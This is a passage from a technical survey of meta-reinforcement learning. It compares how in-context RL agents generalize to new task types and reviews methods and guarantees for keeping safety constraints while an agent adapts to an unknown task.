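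Tests that draw training and test tasks from the same distribution mostly measure interpolation. If 50 training speeds and one test speed come from the same continuous distribution, each of the 51 has a 1/51 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. The test speed therefore has a 2/51 chance, or about 4%, of falling outside the training range. The same reasoning applies to goals along a line. In two or more dimensions, the training sample leaves more gaps, but the test goals still come from the same region as the training goals.

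Kwon and colleagues' structural tests are harder. Goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre during training and near the edges at test time, and the agent can't see them directly. But the rules are the same, and a list of positions still describes every task. In this report's terms, the tasks shift within one family, possibly with some out of support, so they aren't a new kind of task.

In theoretical work, "unseen" can be an even weaker claim. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, train a transformer on recordings from many tasks and deploy it on "new and unseen" ones, which they draw from the training distribution. They also bound how much an idealized version of their policy improves on the policies that made the recordings. The bound is an average over that distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a task of a different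 kind.

### Training on hundreds of tasks

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network to adapt at test time by using a growing record of its experience, while its weights stay fixed. RL² is an early example, and most recent versions use transformers. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent on 209 tasks from ten domains, including controlling robots, driving and heating buildings, and kept another 46 tasks for testing.

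During training, the transformer receives a state and a shuffled set of transitions from the same task, and learns to predict what an expert would do in that state. In theory, this approximates Thompson sampling with the training tasks as the prior, so the theory gives no guarantee for tasks outside that prior.

A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the expert. The table shows plain averages of the rounded scores for individual test tasks. In the third column, the agent starts with no experience of the task. In the last column, it first receives up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations.

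| Domain and number of test tasks | What is new | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots, 11 | Gravity and viscosity | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Industrial control, 5 | Setpoints of 80 to 100, after training on 0 to 75 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SinerGym buildings, 11 | Mixed weather, after training on hot and cool | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Meta-World arm, 5 | Task type | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Kinetix physics puzzles, 6 | Puzzle | 0.3 | 0.3 |
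| Bi-DexHands, two robot hands, 4 | Task type | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The agent did nearly as well as the expert when only parameters changed, even when they went beyond the training range, as in industrial control, but it did far worse on new task types. The clearest comparison is within Meta-World, where the robot and the agent are the same. Polubarov and colleagues report a score of 0.85 without demonstrations on training types with new goal positions. On the five new types, the scores were 0.0, 0.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

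Demonstrations raised the last three of these scores to 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, so the agent could do these tasks but couldn't discover the right behaviour by itself. Polubarov and colleagues also conclude that exploration at test time remains limited. The agent still scored 0.0 with demonstrations on the other two types, picking an object out of a bin and closing a box, so exploration can't be the only problem.

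Some results were worse than random. The two-handed robot had learned to close a door inward, but scored −1.3 when it had to close one outward, and demonstrations raised this only to −1.2. The robot may have kept using the movement it had learned, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. The Kinetix result may be partly due to the difficulty of the puzzles, because Polubarov and colleagues deliberately chose challenging ones for the test.

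The agent also can't attempt a task whose observations or actions have an unfamiliar format, because each format needs its own trained input and output networks. One of the Bi-DexHands test tasks, in which one hand passes an object to the other, had a format that didn't occur in training, so Polubarov and colleagues assigned it a score of 0. The table omits this task.

Using text for every task would avoid this obstacle. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. The test games differ from the training games in their rules and strategies, so they are new kinds of task relative to the meta-training. However, the model's pretraining data probably included text about Mastermind, which makes it hard to say how new the game is.

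New combinations of familiar rules seem easier to handle than new rules. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a model that predicts the next state of a small grid world. The model trained on several mechanisms separately, then had to predict what happens when two act together. It was right 31.6% of the time with no experience of the combination, and 69.3% of the time when given 256 example transitions, with no change to its weights.

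The same model was then tested on a rule it had never trained on, a gate that blocks horizontal movement in certain rows. Examples improved its overall accuracy but made it less accurate when the gate should have blocked the agent, because it often predicted that the agent would pass through. Average accuracy can therefore rise while a model gets the new rule wrong, and an agent that planned with this model would keep walking into the gate.

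### A narrow family or broad training

The main argument for broad training is that designers can't foresee every task that, for example, a household robot will encounter. A guarantee for a narrow family no longer applies when the robot faces a task outside it. The argument for a narrow family is that engineers can check it. If the only unknown is a car's grip on the road, they can measure the range of grip, test the car throughout that range, and detect when its behaviour doesn't fit any value in the range.

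Training on a narrow task family usually takes less data and compute than training on a broad one, but the designers of a narrow family have to do more work to establish which tasks belong in it. Polubarov and colleagues used about 710 million transitions, a network with 928 million parameters and eight high-end graphics processors. They also needed an expert for every training task. They trained each humanoid expert for 30 million steps, and some experts for the two-handed robot remained unreliable after more than 1.5 billion. On Meta-World, McLean and colleagues report that training one multi-task agent took about 6 hours for 10 task types and 25 hours for 50.

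**Adaptation speed.** An agent trained on a broader family of tasks has more possibilities to rule out. As with known lists of tasks, how much this slows adaptation depends on how many possibilities a single observation can eliminate. A robot that sees a door handle can immediately dismiss every task that involves drawers, so going from 10 task types to 1,000 need not slow it down much. When tasks look alike until the agent receives a reward, an agent trained on a narrow family adapts much faster.

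For a narrow family with a complete list of clearly separated tasks, regret provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. For a broad distribution, there are proven bounds on average performance if the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. But researchers pick the task types in benchmarks by hand, so these bounds don't carry over to whatever types a robot meets later. None of the theorems covered here predicts how performance on new types improves with the number of training types.

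Testing can partly make up for the lack of proof, but it requires more task types than current benchmarks provide. Even if the test types were a random sample of future ones, an agent that succeeded on all five test types in ML45 would show only, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than about 45% of types. To bring that limit below 5%, it would have to succeed on all of 59 randomly chosen types.

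If engineers can list and measure a machine's variations, training on the narrow family is the better choice, with a check for tasks that don't fit and an ordinary learning algorithm to fall back on. No such list is credible for a household robot, and broad training at least makes fewer tasks unfamiliar. The robot's designers can use a log of past jobs to estimate how often new types will still turn up. If jobs keep arriving from the same mix, the chance that the next one is of a new type is roughly the share of logged jobs whose type has occurred only once. If the log has 1,000 jobs and 80 are the only one of their type, that chance is about 8%.

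## Keeping safety constraints while adapting to an unknown task

Suppose an agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other an alarm that must never go off. Opening the wrong door even once is a failure, however low the agent's regret.

Safety during adaptation is harder to achieve than good final performance because the agent has to act before it knows its task, and later improvement doesn't undo any harm it causes in the meantime. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a separate limit on the expected cost of every test episode, so that careful later episodes can't make up for a dangerous first one.

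### Limits on average and limits at every state

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost for each action in each state and a budget d. The problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. A policy that satisfies the constraint in a task is feasible there. Its margin is d − J_c(π), which is negative if it exceeds the budget. In constrained meta-reinforcement learning, every task in the family is a CMDP, and the costs may differ between tasks as well as the rewards and transitions.

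This constraint limits the average cost across episodes. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 is feasible. A stricter, state-wise constraint forbids the agent from entering any unsafe state. When transitions are random, often no policy can guarantee this, so in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) require the agent to avoid unsafe states with high probability.

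### Violations averaged over tasks

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) study tasks that arrive one after another. In each task, an existing algorithm called CRPO improves the return while the constraints hold and, when one is violated, reduces the corresponding cost. After each task, the meta-learner adjusts the policy that CRPO will start from in the next one.

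After T tasks with M learning steps each, the average amount by which the final policies exceed their budgets is at most of order

(1/√M) · √(1/√T + E/T + D²).

D² measures how far the tasks' learned policies are from the best common starting policy, and E is the accumulated error in estimating that distance. Experience with earlier tasks helps when the tasks are similar, because D is then small. Otherwise, a term of order D/√M remains however many tasks the agent has seen, and halving it requires four times as many steps per task.

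The guarantee is weak in two ways. It bounds an average over tasks, which can be small across 100 tasks even if one task exceeds its budget by 100 times that average. It also covers only the policy that CRPO returns at the end of each task, and CRPO starts to reduce a cost only after a policy has exceeded that cost's limit. In experiments on a frozen lake with holes and on a swinging two-link robot, the learned starting policies led to higher rewards and fewer violations sooner than simpler starting points. Khattar and colleagues leave zero violation to future work.

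### Safety at every step, if the task is known

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require the meta-policy to be feasible in every task of the family. In a new task, the agent starts from this policy and repeatedly updates it by the formula

new π(a | s) ∝ exp( f(s, a) + [A(s, a) − Σ uᵢ Aᵢ(s, a)] / η ).

Here f(s, a) is the current policy's score for action a. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average action in state s, and Aᵢ(s, a) is the corresponding difference for cost i. The multipliers uᵢ weight the costs, and η limits the size of the step. If the current policy is feasible and the step is small enough, the updated policy is also feasible and its return is at least as high. The same holds for each later step, so every policy during adaptation is feasible, a property Xu and Zhu call anytime safety.

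Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) write in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* that this result assumes a known test task. The formula supports their reading, because A and Aᵢ are advantages in the test task, and computing them exactly requires that task's transitions, rewards and costs. The task can still be "unseen" in that it didn't occur in training. An agent without a description of the task would have to estimate the advantages from experience, and the theorem has no term for errors in those estimates.

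Safety also trades off against return. With the strict constraint on the meta-policy, Xu and Zhu compare the adapted policy only with the best policy that stays a certain amount below each budget. If they relax the constraint, they can compare it with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may then exceed a budget by up to that amount. In their experiments with simulated robots, they report the highest cost on any test task, a more demanding measure than an average.

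### One policy that is safe in every task

Ni and Kamgarpour allow the test task to be unknown to the agent, as long as it comes from the training distribution. Because the task is unknown, they need a simultaneous Slater condition, meaning that for some ξ > 0, a single policy satisfies the constraints with a margin of at least ξ in every task of the family. For a car, this could be a policy of driving slowly enough to avoid collisions on every road surface. The ordinary Slater condition requires only that each task have such a policy, which can differ between tasks.

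Their method extends Policy Collection-Elimination, which tries out promising policies directly and would therefore be unsafe here. Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

1. Draw N tasks and select a small cover, so that nearly all of the sampled tasks are within a distance ε of a task in the cover. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any of their rewards, costs or probabilities.
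2. If N is too small to estimate the coverage reliably, double it and start again.
3. For each task in the cover, learn a nearly optimal policy.
4. Learn one safe policy with a margin of at least ξ in every task of the cover. One way is to keep adjusting the policy to the task where its violation is currently worst.
5. Record the return and margin of each policy from step 3 in its own task, and those of the safe policy in the same task.

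In the test task, the agent then does the following:

6. Choose the candidate policy with the highest recorded return.
7. At the start of each episode, pick the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise, and follow it throughout the episode. At first, α is 0.
8. Compare the average return and margin with the values predicted from the records. If they differ by more than chance and the tolerance allow, drop the candidate and return to step 6 with α = 0.
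9. After enough matching episodes, raise α and return to step 8. Stop raising it when it is close to 1.

The first increase in α allows for the worst possible candidate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each step adds between −1 and 1 to the margin, so no policy's margin can be below −10. The safe policy has a recorded margin of 2, and test episodes have confirmed a margin of at least 1. If we ignore ε, the formula sets α to 1/11. Even if the candidate's margin is −10, the mixture's margin is at least 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0. Later increases use the mixture's measured margin, and each raises the odds of picking the candidate by half, so about 17 more bring α to 99%.

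Each increase in α requires many episodes. With 100,000 planned episodes and δ = 0.01, where δ sets the risk of error, the rule requires about 14,000 episodes with the safe policy before the first increase. The required number rises as the mixture's margin shrinks. If the candidate uses its entire budget, α reaches only about a third after all 100,000 episodes.

The mixture is also safe only on average. When α is 1/11, the agent runs the untested candidate for one whole episode in 11, and that candidate may cause harm every time. The theorem permits this because it defines safe exploration as using only policies whose expected cost is within the budget.

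### How many samples safety takes

Let C be the smallest number of tasks such that a new task is within ε of one of them with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the C(D) of the original method, C is finite for continuous parameters such as friction. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ log C, every policy used in the test is feasible. This probability also accounts for the random draw of the test task, so the policies may be unsafe on a rare task that is not within ε of any of the C tasks.

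For C = 100 and a total failure probability of 5%, δ must be about 0.00074. The first batch then has about 95 million sampled tasks, but the trainer only has to solve those in the cover.

To end with a feasible policy within order ε of the best, the agent needs on the order of

C / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

samples from the test task, leaving out logarithms. C now refers to a cover with the much smaller distance ξε(1 − γ)³. Halving the safety margin ξ multiplies the number of samples by four, and by about eight if one evenly spread parameter describes the tasks, because C doubles too.

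The best comparable method without meta-training has |S|²|A|/(1 − γ) in place of C, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 49 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 96,000. With ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cover distance is 0.0001, so C is on the order of 10,000 for one parameter spread evenly over a range of length 1, and 100 million for two. Meta-training therefore helps with one such parameter, but with two it helps only if the distribution is concentrated.

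Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, every algorithm needs as many samples as the formula gives, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even for algorithms that may try any action in any state and only need their final policy to be feasible. For these distributions, staying feasible throughout therefore increases the number of samples needed by at most logarithmic factors, provided that one policy is safe in all tasks.

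The method was tested on a 7 × 7 grid in which a random action sometimes replaces the chosen one. The agent can reach the goal by a short route between unsafe cells or by a longer one along the edge. The noise level varies between tasks but is mostly close to 0.3, and more noise makes the short route riskier. Over ten test tasks, the method had roughly half the regret of the best of three baselines, one of which was Xu and Zhu's method. All four methods stayed within the safety limit.

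A safe policy is easy to find in this task family because a policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at every lower one, so solving the noisiest task was enough. The safety constraint also allows the agent to enter unsafe cells occasionally. Each entry has a cost of 10 and the discounted cost limit is 1.5, so a policy that entered an unsafe cell on its third step in 18% of episodes would still be feasible.

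### When no first action is safe in both tasks

The two-door example violates the simultaneous condition. The alarm is behind door 1 in task A and behind door 2 in task B. The agent must open a door at the start of each episode, and its budget is 0.1 alarms per episode. Each task is easy by itself, since opening the door without the alarm leaves a margin of 0.1. But a policy that opens door 1 with probability q sets off an average of q alarms in task A and 1 − q in task B. These sum to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, at least five times the budget.

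Neither more training nor memory helps, because the agent has no evidence about the task before its first action. The designer has to raise the budget above ½, tell the agent which task it faces, or give it a harmless way to find out.

A peephole would be one such way. If the agent can look through it indefinitely, the policy "keep looking" never sets off the alarm in either task, so the simultaneous condition holds. If the agent can look only once and must then open a door, the condition can fail again, because Ni and Kamgarpour's policies depend only on the current state and can't use what the agent saw unless the state records it. A policy that remembers what the agent saw would be perfectly safe in this case.

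### The probability of staying safe

Li and colleagues make safety depend on the agent's belief b over tasks as well as its physical state s. Let g be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't. The safety value of a policy is the probability, under the current belief, that the agent never enters an unsafe state. This equals the expected product of g over all time steps, since a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

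The highest achievable safety values satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision through the values of the situations it can lead to:

Q(s, b, a) = g(s) · Σ P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′),

V(s, b) = max over a of Q(s, b, a).

The sum is over every observation o the agent might make next. As in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, P is an average over the belief, and each observation leads to a new state s′ and a new belief b′. The safety of an action is zero if the agent is already in an unsafe state. Otherwise, it is the average safety of the states and beliefs the action might lead to, assuming the agent makes the safest choices from then on.

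If the agent believes with probability b that the alarm is behind door 1, its safety value before opening a door is the larger of b and 1 − b, which is only ½ when b = ½. With a single look through the peephole, the value becomes 1, because the agent will know where the alarm is whatever it sees. The equation therefore gives the agent a reason to gather information even when doing so earns no reward.

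The equation has a technical problem, which is that Q = 0 everywhere also solves it. Li and colleagues therefore add a safety discount factor γ_h:

Q(s, b, a) = g(s) · [(1 − γ_h) + γ_h · Σ P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′)].

This version has exactly one solution, and each application of the equation multiplies the error in an estimate by at most γ_h. Its value is the probability of staying safe until the episode ends, if the episode has a 1 − γ_h chance of ending after each step. For any fixed policy, this value approaches the original safety value as γ_h approaches 1, but the two can be far apart when γ_h is below 1. With γ_h = 0.99, a policy with a 0.1% risk of failure at every step gets a value of about 0.91, although it is certain to fail eventually.

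### From safety values to a safety filter

The practical algorithm, ISDAC, infers a task code with an encoder like PEARL's. It trains one policy for reward, another for safety, and a network that estimates the safety value. If the estimated safety value of the reward policy's action is below a threshold, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead.

The theorems assume exact beliefs and finite sets of states and actions, and they don't bound the errors of the learned networks. The algorithm also departs from the theory by giving the safety network a random sample from the encoder's distribution over codes instead of the distribution itself. In the two-door example, the sample could point to either task, so the network might rate a door as safe when the evidence is evenly split.

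Both experiments used the simulated HalfCheetah robot. In one, it had to run forward or backward without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, the target speed ranged from 0 to 3 but the limit was 1.5, so about half the tasks rewarded the robot for breaking the limit. PEARL earned high returns with many violations. A version of PEARL with a penalty on expected cost had fewer violations, but the number was still not close to zero. ISDAC had almost none and kept a competitive return, giving up reward when the target was above the limit. These results come from three training runs per method. Li and colleagues left out the methods from Khattar and colleagues and from Xu and Zhu because they could not get those methods to perform satisfactorily within the same amount of experience.

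Within each task family, only the reward changed, while the speed limit and the robot's physics stayed the same. The agent therefore didn't need to know its task to tell which actions were safe, and standing still was safe in every task. The experiments show that the filter works on a moving robot, but not whether it handles uncertainty about what is dangerous.

Work on hidden physics is closer to that problem. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden parameters from recent transitions and uses the resulting predictions to screen actions. Its predictor was almost as accurate as one given the true parameters and led to fewer safety violations than a transformer of similar size.

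### What holds outside the family

| Result | Assumption about the test task | Safety guarantee | For a task outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Similar to earlier tasks | Small average excess cost of the final policies | Excess cost of the final policy still shrinks with practice |
| Xu and Zhu | Advantages known, starting policy feasible | Expected cost within budget at every step of adaptation | Holds only if the starting policy is feasible there |
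| Ni and Kamgarpour | Drawn from the training distribution, one policy safe in all tasks | Expected cost within budget for every policy used, with high probability | Safe start only very close to a covered task |
| Li and colleagues | Drawn from the prior | Highest probability of never entering an unsafe state, averaged over the belief | None |

Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action a small minimum probability. This keeps CRPO's bound finite on any task with the same states and actions, so the final policy's excess cost still falls in proportion to 1/√M. However, this guarantee comes from CRPO itself rather than meta-training, and it doesn't limit the costs incurred during adaptation.

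Xu and Zhu use the task family only to ensure a feasible starting policy. If that policy is also feasible in a task outside the family, and the agent knows the advantages there, the updates remain safe. If the policy isn't feasible, the first episode may already violate the constraint.

Ni and Kamgarpour name distribution shift as future work, but their proof already covers some tasks just outside the family. A policy's margin changes by at most L times the distance between two tasks, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9, L is 190. A safe policy with a margin of 2 therefore stays feasible if no reward, cost or probability differs by more than about 0.01 from its value in a covered task. The agent bases later increases in α on measurements from the test task, so the proof that they are safe doesn't require the task to belong to the family. The agent is unprotected in the first stage,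 when it runs the safe policy thousands of times before it can confirm the margin. It may also run out of candidates, as in Policy Collection-Elimination. Continuing with the safe policy would then be the obvious choice if that policy's measured margin is positive.

Any error in the belief carries over to Li and colleagues' safety value and to the filter. If the alarm was behind door 1 in every training task, the agent gives door 2 a safety value of 1, even if the alarm is now behind door 2. For shifts within the family, the earlier bound for small shifts still applies, so a shift of total variation distance t lowers a fixed policy's average probability of staying safe by at most t. But that average can be high even if the policy is unsafe every time on a rare task.

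The evidence for safety further outside the training distribution is experimental. Moeini and colleagues train a network to adapt from its record of rewards and costs, penalizing every episode that exceeds the cost budget. They then test it with goals and obstacles in places that did not occur in training. They prove that, under idealized conditions, their training updates converge only to policies that solve the constrained problem, but this doesn't bound the cost after such a shift. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same aim but trains its network on fixed recordings.

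In the tests by Moeini and colleagues, returns rose and costs fell as the agent gained experience, and their method did better than earlier ones, including Xu and Zhu's. When costs fall with experience, they are highest in the first episodes, so an average over the whole test can hide early violations. Tests of safe adaptation should therefore report the cost of the first episode separately for each task.
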